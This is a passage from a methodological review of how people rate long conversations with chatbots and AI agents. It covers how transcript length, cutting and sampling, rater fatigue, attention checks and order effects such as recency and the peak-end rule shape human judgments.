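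*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, found a much smaller gap. It reports agreement for single-turn items and multi-turn conversations across three stages of checking and three school subjects, using Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for a fixed number of raters per item. Agreement was lower for conversations in all nine comparisons, but only by 0.03 to 0.06. For crowd workers judging mathematics, for example, it was 0.73 for single turns and 0.67 for conversations. The paper suggests that raters of conversations were unsure when a risk appeared, and whether an early message was a legitimate teaching step or already part of the problem. The single-turn and multi-turn items were different, so their content may account for some or all of the gap.

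### When the right answer is known

In *Spot The Bot* (Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues, 2020), raters decided whether each party in a conversation was a person or a chatbot, so their judgments could be checked against a known answer, unlike the ratings collected by Siro and colleagues and the Alexa researchers. The researchers let pairs of chatbots talk to each other, mixed in conversations between people, and showed raters only the opening of each one. For everyday dialogues, the openings were two, three or five exchanges long, with one message from each party per exchange. Different people judged each length of the same conversation, so having read a shorter opening could not influence anyone's verdict on a longer one.

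The table shows how often raters mistook each chatbot for a person in the everyday dialogues.

| Chatbot | Two exchanges | Three exchanges | Five exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30% | 34% | 22% |
| Reply selector based on BERT | 22% | 21% | 15% |
| Sequence-to-sequence model | 20% | 17% | 11% |
| Deliberately weak model | 11% | 11% | 4% |

Raters' error rate, averaged over the four chatbots, was 21% for transcripts of both two and three exchanges, and 13% for five. Raters also chose "unsure" less often on longer transcripts. Agreement between raters did not differ significantly with length, so measuring agreement alone would not have shown the improvement in accuracy.

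More text helped less with ranking the chatbots. Neither chatbot won when raters recognised both as bots, and ties rose from 72% of judgments with two exchanges to 81% with five. The judgments that did produce a winner separated the systems more clearly, with GPT-2's share of wins rising from 75% to 81% and the sequence-to-sequence model's falling from 46% to 34%. But there were fewer of these judgments, so the differences were statistically less certain. Teams comparing systems may therefore need more conversations if they use longer ones, at least when the question has only a few possible answers.

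Deriu and colleagues also tried letting raters choose how much to read. Raters opened a conversation one message at a time and could decide at any point. They earned points for correct answers and lost points for each message they opened, and the winner received a bonus. Some raters always decided after a single exchange, which made their answers close to random. Others opened the entire conversation before deciding. The researchers dropped the idea because it needed too much adjustment to be practical. Raters might choose more sensibly without a penalty for reading.

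The accuracy gain may not apply to other questions. A single absurd reply can expose a chatbot, so a rater who has found one can ignore everything else. Someone rating the overall quality of advice has to weigh good replies against bad ones, and a longer transcript gives them more evidence but makes the weighing harder. Raters could also spot chatbots quickly in 2020. A current system might make no obvious mistakes in its first fifty messages, in which case reading ten would help the rater very little.

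### The missing experiment

All the controlled comparisons of length described here stop at about ten messages. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned raters to transcripts of different lengths beyond 30 turns. We therefore don't know whether, or at what length, the effort of reading a longer transcript starts to outweigh the benefit of the extra evidence.

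One way to test the effect of length is to place the same mistake in every transcript and vary the number of uneventful messages around it. Any drop in the number of raters who notice the mistake would then be due to length. This would be a better test than cutting sixty-turn conversations at different points, because the longer versions would contain different events as well as more text. A second comparison could measure the benefit of longer transcripts by adding messages that contain evidence, such as further mistakes. Both comparisons would need to ask raters the same question throughout, which the Alexa study did not do.

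Such an experiment would be expensive because people would have to read many long transcripts. For the same reason, most projects cut long transcripts, have people read only parts of them, or collect only short ones.

### Cutting conversations short

*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared human tutors with an AI tutor that helped simulated pupils with mathematics problems. The human tutors' conversations averaged about ten turns, while the AI tutor's ranged from 5 to 60. In early tests, people took much longer to choose between long dialogues and kept scrolling back and forth, so the researchers cut every conversation to its first five turns. They argued that the tone of a conversation is usually set by then, and that five items are the lower limit of average working memory. The second argument is weak because that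 limit applies to separate items held in mind, and the raters could see both excerpts on the screen.

Raters can disagree about subjective qualities even when transcripts are short. In one study, 35 people who reported teaching experience judged 210 pairs of short excerpts, with five raters per pair. Fleiss' kappa was only 0.11 for conciseness, 0.17 for scaffolding (helping pupils to find the answer themselves), 0.22 for engagement and 0.25 for empathy.

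The cut most obviously affected ratings of conciseness. Raters judged the AI tutor more concise on average, although its complete conversation was longer in 135 pairs and shorter in only 68. When the human tutor's complete conversation was shorter, raters chose the human tutor as more concise in just 40% of cases. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that human tutors may start slowly and then progress faster in the part that raters never saw. They also suggest that the AI tutor's wording gave an impression of progress.

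Rating the full conversations could also have changed the result in the AI tutor's favour. In 45 of the human tutors' conversations, 40 messages gave the pupil information directly instead of helping them work it out, and the researchers think this happened more often later on. If so, the cut made the human tutors look better at scaffolding than they were. A cut can favour different systems on different qualities, and a team can't correct for this without looking at the part that was cut.

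Raters also did not see the pupil's first attempt at the problem, which came before the excerpt. They found the AI tutor more engaging than the human tutor when it continued from the last correct step in that attempt, but preferred the human tutor when the AI tutor ignored the attempt and started again. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that raters saw no reason for the fresh start and blamed the AI tutor for it. Missing context made the film raters more generous but may have made these raters harsher, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score can't correct for it.

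### Reading only parts

Some conversations are too long for anyone to read in full. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) generated 100 chats for *BEAM*, a test of language models' memory described in *Beyond a Million Tokens*. The chats range from about 128,000 to 10 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Chats in the shortest group average 107 turns, and those in the longest average 7,757. A turn here appears to be an exchange with any follow-up questions, and averages nearly three messages.

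Two raters with computer science backgrounds scored each chat for coherence, realism and depth. They read the first 25 turns, 25 in the middle and 25 near the end, plus some random turns in between. In a trial on 20 chats, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.70 to 0.78, well above most of the figures for short conversations.

This method gives raters a fair impression of style and subject matter at several points, but it is much less suited to judging coherence over the whole chat. Seventy-five turns are about 70% of an average chat in the shortest group but only 1% of one in the longest. If a character's job changes without explanation between turns 900 and 5,000, a rater has to read both places to notice. Someone who reads a random 1% of turns has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing both halves of a given contradiction. Two raters who read the same stretches will also miss the same faults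 elsewhere, so high agreement between them doesn't show that the whole chat is coherent.

The longest chats received higher average scores than the shortest on all three qualities, including a perfect 5 for depth. They may really have been better, since Tavakoli and colleagues planned them more elaborately. But faults in the unread parts could not lower the scores, and the longest chats had by far the largest unread parts.

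The 75 turns selected for raters to read in each of the 100 chats came to about 90,000 tokens, the length of a novel, at roughly 1,200 tokens per turn. Raters may have skimmed even these turns, so it would be useful to know how long they spent on them.

### Making long conversations costly

A labelling task can also keep conversations short without anyone cutting them. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) collected 200 emotional conversations between 11 people and various language models. Participants had to complete at least five exchanges per conversation and could continue as long as they liked. Of the 200 conversations, 162 had only five or six exchanges, and the longest had eleven.

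Lubrano and colleagues attribute this to the work each exchange created. After the conversation, participants went back through it and checked their labels for changes in mood. For each of the model's replies, they answered at least ten yes-or-no questions twice, once for what the model had done and once for what they would have preferred. They then wrote an ideal reply and compared it with two replies from the model. Participants contributed an average of 18 conversations each, so most would soon have learned how much work another exchange would add.

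The resulting ratings are detailed and come from the people who took part, but those people had a reason to end their conversations early. The method leaves out users who return to the same worry for an hour or become frustrated after the twentieth reply, and a model's emotional conduct may matter most in these cases. *AttuneBench* found no significant difference between models' scores on shorter and longer conversations. However, the longer group had only 38 conversations, none beyond eleven exchanges, so the result provides little evidence about extended ones.

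Lubrano and colleagues tested how well 11 language models could predict participants' answers about what the original model had done. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 86.6% in the first third of a conversation to 83.2% in the last. They suggest that the subject drifted or the later replies were more ambiguous, but accuracy would also have fallen if participants answered less carefully towards the end.

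## Does raters' attention decline as they read?

Lubrano and colleagues found that models predicted participants' answers slightly less well late in a conversation, and careless answers were one possible reason. A rater may read the fortieth turn of a transcript less carefully than the fourth, or the twentieth transcript of the day less carefully than the second. People call both fatigue, but they need different remedies, because a break between transcripts won't help a rater whose attention drifts halfway through a long one.

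### How to detect each decline

Researchers could test for a decline within a transcript by planting the same error at turn 5 in one copy and at turn 40 in another, then giving the copies to different raters. The error should be self-contained, such as a wrong sum, so that raters can spot it without remembering anything earlier. Raters should also mark errors as they read. If they only give a rating at the end, some will have forgotten the early error, which could hide a loss of attention later in the transcript.

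Such an experiment needs many readings. If 80% of raters notice the early error and 70% notice the late one, researchers need about 290 readings of each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With transcripts of 7,000 words, that is nearly 300 hours of reading in total.

Measuring a decline in attention over a working session requires a different study design. Researchers could show the same transcripts to some raters at the start of a shift and to others at the end, so that any difference in average ratings comes from timing. Transcripts with a known answer would show whether late ratings were less accurate or only more lenient. Giving a random half of the raters a break would help separate tiredness from a change in standards, because rest should restore accuracy but may not undo leniency.

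### How long the reading takes

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute, and most read between 175 and 300. Older adults and people reading in a second language are slower.

An AI agent's record of 65,000 tokens contains about 49,000 words, by the common rule of thumb that a token is three-quarters of a word. An average reader needs 3 hours and 26 minutes to read it once, before judging anything. Someone who reads 300 words per minute needs 2 hours and 43 minutes, and someone who reads 175 needs 4 hours and 40 minutes. These figures are rough, because agents' records contain code and machine output that people may skip or have to study slowly.

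The same calculation casts doubt on how thoroughly raters read even the excerpts from the very long chats in *BEAM*. Tavakoli and colleagues selected 75 turns from each chat, about 90,000 tokens, which would take an average reader 4 hours and 45 minutes. Each of the two raters would have needed over 470 hours, or about twelve working weeks, to read the excerpts from all 100 chats. Reading one of the 10-million-token chats in full would take about 525 hours.

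Some teams help raters find their way through the text. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave summaries written by a language model to 22 students looking for the source of failures in agent records averaging 156 steps.

A short conversation can also involve a lot of reading if raters have to check it against documents. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks*, Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues (2025) studied people who created and reviewed conversations in which a chatbot answers from retrieved passages. The conversations averaged four to eight question-and-answer pairs, but in-house staff took 30 to 45 minutes to review each one.

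### Ratings over a working day

The best evidence on long shifts comes from marking spoken English exams. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 raters under four schedules that differed in total hours per day and in time worked without a break. The raters scored about 14,000 recorded answers from the TOEFL test. Of these, 5,446 already had an agreed "true" score, so the researchers could measure accuracy as well as agreement.

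Accuracy was high overall, but exam raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were on average more accurate, consistent and productive. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions. This supports regular breaks for people who rate conversations, although the best schedule for them may differ. Exam raters can stop after any answer because each lasts about a minute, whereas someone reading a 65,000-token record would pass two hours long before reaching the end.

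Tired raters may become more generous as well as less accurate. In one experiment with essays by learners of English, markers gave the highest scores to the last four essays and wrote the fewest comments on them. Fewer comments suggest less effort, but unless different markers read the essays in different orders, the higher scores may mean only that the last essays were better.

Working times alone can't show whether a rater who speeds up has learned the task or has tired and started to skim. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that people labeled faster over about the first 25 tweets as they got used to the task. The study used only each person's first 50 tweets, partly to avoid the effects of fatigue.

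Some studies of conversations record how long raters worked but not whether their judgments got worse. In *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026), twelve computer scientists each judged how well 60 machine-generated or reference dialogues followed a given story. Sessions averaged 56 minutes, or less than a minute per dialogue. Three people judged each dialogue, and the paper reports their agreement for the session as a whole. If the order varied between raters, the same data could show whether they agreed less on dialogues they reached late.

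Without such measurements, researchers have to guess how much fatigue matters. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated labellers whose performance fell as they worked. Because data were lacking, the study assumed the size of the fall, using a loss of 2% at each threshold as an example, and treated 50 labels as a reasonable point for fatigue to begin. Its results show how a scheduling method behaves under these assumptions, but they don't measure how quickly people tire.

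### Ratings over several weeks

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches between mid-March and late May. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. This version of kappa calculates chance agreement as if all labels were equally likely, so the values are not directly comparable with Cohen's kappa.

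The students also began giving the same label in longer runs. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most consistently for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but careful labelling also produces runs. Negative and neutral tweets each made up just over 40% of the final dataset, so the average run would be about 1.6 labels if the tweets appeared in random order. A late batch with fewer positive tweets could have longer runs without anyone paying less attention.

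Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Later batches coincided with tests and coursework deadlines, and the students spread them over more days, so the effects of tiredness, competing work and long gaps are hard to separate.

Agreement of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a subjective judgment. The labelling tool hid each student's labels from the others, but students in the same room could still talk. If they sometimes conferred, their early agreement was inflated, and part of the later fall was a return to independent judgment.

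Neither working speed nor tweet length explained the decline in agreement. Raters sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was still stable. Agreement was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, but the longest group included all tweets of 16 tokens or more, so this null result can't be applied to long transcripts.

Another project, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), found no decline in agreement when people labelled the same material for techniques of social influence before and after a long period of similar work. They were faster the second time, and agreement between them, measured by alpha, went from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among experts it rose from 0.383 to 0.405, and among the others it stayed at about 0.29. This is a better test than comparing successive batches, because the later items can't be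 harder than the earlier ones. However, each person's labels from the two rounds matched only moderately, with an average alpha of 0.44.

### Attention within one text

Evidence about lapses in attention during a single task comes mostly from psychology experiments. A meta-analysis of data from individual participants found that people's minds wander more often the longer they work on a task (*Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance*, 2025). Estimates suggest that people's minds wander 20 to 40% of the time while they read. In a 20-minute attention task, military personnel whose minds wandered more as the task went on also tended to show a larger drop in performance.

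Psychologists disagree about why attention declines over time. According to Brosowsky et al. (2020), one explanation is that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource, and another is that people gradually lose the motivation to do well. If raters run out of a resource, they need rest, but if they lose motivation, better pay or more feedback might keep them reading carefully.

Rosenthal and colleagues found that effort can vary considerably between groups doing the same job. In-house annotators, who were paid by the hour and could talk to the researchers directly, took 60 to 75 minutes to create a conversation. Workers from an outside company, who were paid for each accepted conversation, took 30 to 45 minutes and reported reading fewer passages. The groups also differed in age, experience and supervision, so pay may not be the reason. Still, fatigue alone is unlikely to explain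 the outside workers' shorter times.

Attention does not always fall quickly. Brysbaert describes reading tests by the psychologist Miles Tinker in which students had to find one word that did not fit in each 30-word paragraph. Students typically read 309 words per minute in a test lasting under two minutes, and averaged 317 in a 1955 study lasting 30 minutes. The texts were easy enough that students almost always found the word, so they apparently kept up both speed and accuracy for half an hour. But each paragraph gave them a new problem to solve, whereas a rater may read dozens of good replies before finding anything to mark.

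*The Art of Audience Engagement* (2025) had 60 people read only a fifth of each speech, or between half a page and a page, because internal tests suggested that raters would struggle to read whole speeches. Each person rated 12 speeches in about 20 minutes. Because they read only excerpts, the study can't show how attention changes over a full speech.

Measured evidence of fatigue comes from exam answers, essays, tweets and laboratory tasks. This work makes it reasonable to infer that raters lose attention during a sixty-turn conversation, but the size of the loss is unknown.

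### Catching careless raters

An impossibly short working time is the clearest sign that someone has not read a transcript. Brysbaert cites a review concluding that people can't read more than 1,000 words per minute without losing much of the meaning. Anyone who rates a 6,000-word transcript in under six minutes has therefore skipped or barely understood a large part of it. A limit based on 300 words per minute would require 20 minutes and catch more skimming, but would also reject some unusually fast readers.

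A long working time is much weaker evidence, because a rater can leave the page open and do something else, but it may still be informative. *The influence of training and experience on rater performance* (Davis, 2016) followed 20 experienced teachers marking spoken English tests and found that the more accurate markers took longer to decide. The tweet study found no link between speed and agreement, perhaps because tweets are so short that skimming saves little time.

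Giving the same answer to every item in a list is another warning sign, although a rater may honestly find a conversation good in every respect. Including a few statements that describe a fault, such as "the system ignored what I said", helps to tell honest answers from careless ones, because an attentive rater who liked the conversation would answer those items differently.

Projects also insert items with known answers. Müller and colleagues used two attention checks for film conversations, both of them extra items that told the rater which answer to choose. These could catch someone who clicked without reading the questions, but someone who read the questions and skipped the conversation could still pass. The planted bad conversation tested more directly whether raters read the conversation, but it was meant to be obviously nonsensical or incoherent, so raters may have recognised it from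 a few lines.

Passing an attention check at the start shows only that the rater was paying attention then. Suppose every rater reads the opening carefully, but by turn 40 one is so tired that they notice only 60% of obvious errors. This rater and one who is still fully alert would both pass a check in the opening, so its results can't be used to tell them apart.

A single late check is not enough either, because the tired rater would pass it 60% of the time. With three late checks, that rater would pass all of them only about 22% of the time. But a careful rater who notices 95% of obvious errors would fail at least one about 14% of the time, so a project that rejects people after one failure would lose some good raters.

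Late checks are more informative if their position varies, so that raters can't learn where to look. A planted error changes the quality of the conversation, so ratings of the altered copy should not count towards the system's score. Raters who expect planted errors may also read more carefully than usual. Asking a question about turn 40 after the rater has finished leaves the conversation unchanged, but a wrong answer could mean the rater read the turn and forgot it.

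### Limiting the workload

Some projects leave raters to manage their own fatigue. The instructions in *Improving Multi-turn Task Completion in Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2025) warned that reading many conversations could cause mild fatigue or strain, and advised people to take breaks as needed. Workers paid per conversation earn nothing while they rest, so they may take fewer breaks than they need unless breaks are scheduled and paid.

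Capping the number of transcripts also doesn't reliably limit a rater's work. A rater can finish ten short film conversations in under half an hour, while one long agent record could take a whole morning. Detailed questions add more work, as they did for the participants in *AttuneBench*. A cap on words and questions would be more useful.

Rosenthal and colleagues let reviewers stop reading a conversation as soon as they found a reason to reject it. This is enough for deciding whether to accept or reject the conversation, but not for measuring how often a system fails, because any faults after the stopping point go unrecorded.

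Raters have to take breaks when a transcript takes several hours to read. They may come back more alert but remember less of what the user asked for at the beginning. They would forget less if they stopped where the conversation changes subject and wrote down any unfinished requests before each break.

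## Do the last or most memorable turns count for too much?

Even a rater who reads every turn carefully may give some turns more weight than others in the overall score. Suppose a rater would score the five replies in one conversation 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and those in another 1, 5, 5, 5 and 5. Both conversations average 4.2, but their overall scores will differ if the rater gives more weight to later or earlier replies.

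| Weights for the five replies | Bad last reply (5, 5, 5, 5, 1) | Bad first reply (1, 5, 5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Later replies count more (0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4) | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Earlier replies count more (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 4.6 | 3.4 |

If most raters give extra weight to the same turns, they will agree with one another, so a high kappa or alpha can't show whether that weighting is sensible.

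### Beginnings, endings and intense moments

Psychologists have found that both early and late information can count for too much. In a 1946 experiment, Solomon Asch described an imaginary person to one group with six adjectives, running from "intelligent" to "envious", and gave another group the same list in reverse. The group that heard the favourable words first formed a better impression of the person, which is an example of a primacy effect.

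Primacy also appears in tasks with a correct answer. In the experiments in *Number averaging behavior* (1970), people saw a series of numbers one at a time and guessed the average only at the end. Earlier numbers influenced their guesses more than later ones. That was an error, because every number counts equally towards an average. Unequal weighting is harder to call an error in a conversation, where some turns matter more than others.

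*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the psychology and reports that the opposite pattern, a recency effect, is more likely when people judge immediately, while the latest information is still fresh. Raters who score a transcript as soon as they finish reading it are in this situation.

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. In one trial of a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most people chose to repeat the longer trial, even though it involved more pain overall.

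A simple version of the rule averages the peak and the end. Suppose a user would rate five replies 3, 4, 1, 3 and 4, where 3 is neutral. The ordinary average is 3, but the most intense reply (the 1) and the last reply (the 4) average 2.5. Adding ten more replies rated 4 before the last one would raise the ordinary average to about 3.7 but leave the peak-end value at 2.5. Under this rule, one terrible reply would lower the rating of a long conversation as much as it would a short one.

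The rule may describe participant raters better than outside raters. A user who spends ten minutes arguing with an assistant feels the frustration directly, as Kahneman's volunteers felt the cold, but someone who reads the transcript later may feel little of it.

### How each new turn changes a judgment

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model of order effects in 1992 that researchers have since tested on legal, financial and other judgments. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it after each new item:

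new belief = old belief + weight × (value of new item − reference point)

The reference point depends on the task. When people estimate an amount, such as the average quality of the replies, the reference point is their current estimate, so each new reply moves the estimate part of the way towards its own value. If four replies worth 5 each are followed by one worth 1, a weight of 0.2 on the last reply lowers the estimate from 5 to 4.2, the ordinary average of all five. A weight of 0.4 lowers it to 3.4.

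A rater who updates an overall judgment after each reply must give each new reply less weight for all of them to count equally. The second reply should get a weight of 1/2, the third 1/3 and the fiftieth only 1/50. If the weight stays constant, recent replies will count for too much. With a constant weight of 0.2, the last ten replies in a fifty-reply conversation would determine about 89% of the final judgment.

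The calculation changes when people treat each item as evidence for or against a claim, such as "this assistant is competent". The reference point is then zero, so good replies have positive values and bad replies negative ones. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that, in this version, the same contrary evidence weakens a strong belief more than a weak one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) add in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* that a strong belief gains less from supporting evidence.

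These two assumptions are enough to produce a recency effect. Suppose a rater's belief that the assistant is competent runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. A good reply has a value of +0.5 and a bad one −0.5. The weight of a bad reply is the current belief, and the weight of a good reply is the distance left to 1.

| Order | Belief at the start | After the first reply | After the second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
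| Good, then bad | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Bad, then good | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The rater ends up doubtful in one order and fairly confident in the other. If both replies are good, the order makes no difference. Replies worth +0.5 and +0.2 bring the belief to 0.8 whichever comes first, because each removes a fixed share of the remaining doubt. Ibrahim and Shehata say the model predicts a strong recency effect for mixed evidence and no order effect for consistent evidence.

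*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that people gave significantly more weight to later items when the evidence was mixed. This recency effect was larger when the items were further apart in value, and training to help people understand the task did not eliminate it. If the same holds for conversations, order should matter most when an assistant gives both excellent and terrible replies, and little when it is good or bad throughout. Warning judges about recency in the instructions may not be enough to remove the effect.

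### Judging after every turn or only at the end

Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions also depend on when people give their judgment. For short series of simple items, they expected recency if people judge after every item and primacy if they judge only at the end. For complex items, they expected recency in both cases, because combining everything at the end takes so much effort that people instead adjust a running judgment. They also expected people to respond less to new items as a series gets longer, which favours primacy. A sixty-turn conversation is both complex and long, so their model doesn't clearly predict either effect.

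When people made their judgments mattered a great deal in a 2025 experiment on legal evidence. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a summary of a criminal case, then four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Some people saw the prosecution's evidence first, and others saw the defence's first. One group judged the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other only after each set of four.

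People who judged the evidence piece by piece showed a clear recency effect. On average, they put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. People who judged complete sets of evidence showed no significant order effect. The lack of an order effect contradicts Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of recency for complex material, though the task took only about nine minutes. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who saw a whole set built a coherent story from it, so the order mattered less.

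In a follow-up, 93 people judged the opening set of evidence piece by piece and the closing set all at once. The order of prosecution and defence again made no significant difference, with average guilt ratings of 61% and 55%. The recency effect therefore seems to depend on judging the latest evidence piece by piece.

Researchers usually study the influence of each turn in a conversation by having people rate every turn and then the whole conversation. Rating each turn may itself cause some of the recency effect they find, and people who rate only the whole conversation may weight the turns differently. The effect may also be a different size in chats than in trial summaries, which present the evidence in two opposing blocks.

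### Later turns in chatbot conversations

Smith and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence that later turns count for more, in a comparison of five ways to evaluate chatbots. Crowd workers talked to one of four related chatbots, including three versions of BlenderBot, until each side had sent six messages. They marked whether each of the chatbot's replies was engaging, human-like and interesting, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on similar qualities at the end.

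Smith and colleagues then used a regression to predict the final rating from the six per-turn ratings. Each turn's coefficient measures how much the final rating changes with that turn's rating when the other five stay the same. The coefficients were generally higher for later turns. Smith and colleagues suggest that workers may have remembered the most recent turns more strongly.

The chats had no task to complete and stopped at a fixed point, so the last reply could not show whether the user had got what they wanted. The result therefore suggests bias more strongly than it would for a conversation about a refund.

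Other explanations remain. Every chat began with "Hi!", and the first replies were typically pleasantries, which gave workers little basis for judging a chatbot's quality. If workers marked these replies almost arbitrarily, the marks would be less correlated with the final rating. Workers may also have let earlier problems affect how they marked later replies. For example, someone annoyed at having read the same joke twice may mark the fifth reply down, so that mark partly reflects the whole conversation. Finally, workers gave the final rating a few seconds after marking the last reply, so they were probably in the same mood.

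The sample was also small for estimating six separate effects. Each chatbot received an average of 68 final ratings, or about 270 in total.

Outside raters of spoken conversations showed a similar pattern. Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021), in *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, collected 687 conversations between real users and an open-domain voice assistant, averaging 11.7 turns, and another 87 with paid users. Internal annotators marked whether each reply had a problem and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5. Later turns had more effect on the overall score, but the paper does not report how much more, so it is hard to judge whether the difference matters in practice.

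In recommendation tasks, the ending often shows whether the system succeeded. In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022), five crowd workers rated each of 40 conversations between people about films, taken from the ReDial collection. The workers first judged three selected replies, then moved to another page to rate the whole conversation, and could not go back.

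A final-turn suggestion that the user accepted influenced the overall impression more than the earlier turns did. Siro and colleagues give no figure for the difference, but the workers' written explanations support the finding. About 11% mentioned success at the end, and one worker praised the system for finally recommending a good film "at the very end".

Slow progress did not necessarily lead to a bad rating. Workers in Siro and colleagues' study counted a conversation as efficient if the recommender made a suitable suggestion within the first three exchanges, and 64% of the inefficient conversations still received a satisfactory overall rating. The researchers say that workers were satisfied as long as the user eventually got a suggestion. This could be because the last turns counted for more, or because workers simply judged whether the user found a film.

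Web search shows the same tendency. In a 2019 laboratory study by Liu and colleagues, people's satisfaction with a whole search session depended mostly on the last query. Here too, the last query is often the one where the person finds the answer or gives up.

### The claim that early turns matter most

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a benchmark of conversations between language models and simulated users, claims the opposite, that early turns disproportionately shape perceived quality. It cites *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) as its source, but that paper's main findings do not support the claim.

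Gooding and Grefenstette studied about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns, in which people used an assistant for tasks such as troubleshooting, learning and brainstorming. Participants rated their own satisfaction from 1 to 5. The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning, measured the distances between messages, and looked for patterns that predicted satisfaction.

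Satisfaction was highest when the first reply was far in meaning from the user's request but the rest of the conversation was stable, with little change in meaning from one message to the next. It was lowest when a close first reply was followed by an unstable conversation. Gooding and Grefenstette interpret this as a reward for recovering from an early error and a penalty for failing to keep up a good start. The result suggests that early turns don't always count most, because a poor start did not keep satisfaction low.

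The evidence for recovery is also weaker than this summary implies. A first reply that asks a clarifying question may be distant in meaning from the request without being bad, and a stable conversation may just be one that stays on one subject. The researchers also chose to present the pairs of measures for which their model predicted the largest gap between the highest and lowest satisfaction. For another of the chosen pairs, this gap was 12.03, although two ratings on a five-point scale can differ by at most 4. Unless the analysis used a different scale, some of the predicted extremes are well outside the range of ratings that participants could give.

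In the paper, satisfaction fell once the distance between the user's first message and the first reply passed a certain threshold, so the start of a conversation matters. Participants were also more satisfied when replies grew closer to the user's requests over the conversation. Neither result compares how much early and late turns count.

The weights that Gong and colleagues use do not favour early turns in practice. In their main setting, the first two turns have a weight of 0.10 each, and the remaining turns share 0.80 equally. Every turn in a ten-turn conversation therefore has a weight of 0.10. But the simulated user may stop early, and in a five-turn conversation the first two turns count for much less than the other three, which have a weight of about 0.27 each.

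Gong and colleagues also report a "warm-up effect" in 16 of the 17 models they tested, in which a language model acting as judge scored the first two turns lower for empathy than later turns. This may mean that models respond more empathetically once they know more about the user, but it doesn't show how much people care about the first two turns. Changing the weights on the early turns to 0.05 or 0.15 did not change the benchmark's ranking of the models.

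### Single very bad replies

The peak-end rule implies that one terrible reply can lower a conversation's rating more than its share of the conversation justifies. A good test would compare conversations whose replies have the same average quality. For example, one conversation could have replies worth 4, 4, 4 and 4, and another could have replies worth 5, 5, 1 and 5. Both average 4 and end well, so if people rated the second conversation lower, that would show that the bad reply had extra weight.

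Gooding and Grefenstette's data bear on this question but don't settle it. When the reply furthest from the user's request was 0.1 further away, participants' satisfaction was about 0.14 points lower. The same increase in the average distance of all replies went with a fall of about 0.13 points, so the furthest reply was hardly more informative than the average. In troubleshooting conversations, the average had the slightly larger effect.

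The two measures are hard to separate, because one very distant reply also raises the average. Longer conversations have more chances to include such a reply, and participants' satisfaction also fell by about 0.08 points for each extra turn. Part of the apparent harm from the worst reply may therefore be due to length.

Memorable turns can also be good ones. In casual conversations, users' satisfaction was related to how close in meaning the best-matching reply was to the user's message. Gooding and Grefenstette suggest that one especially fitting reply can raise satisfaction with a conversation that otherwise wanders. However, the relationship was not linear, and closeness in meaning is only a rough measure of whether the user enjoyed a reply.

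Raters who notice a fault may also be less willing to change their judgment. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) collected 1,131 Chinese conversations between people looking for information and a human posing as a search system. Groups of three outside raters judged how satisfied the user would have been. The raters then revised their ratings and discussed the remaining disagreements about whole conversations.

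The majority usually prevailed, but a lone rater was more likely to change the group's verdict if their score was lower than the others'. Chu and colleagues think that raters who gave low scores had often spotted a specific sign of dissatisfaction. The discussion made the rating more accurate if the others had overlooked the problem, but it may have given one bad moment too much influence if they had seen it and thought it minor. Records of what raters said in these discussions could help tell the two cases apart.

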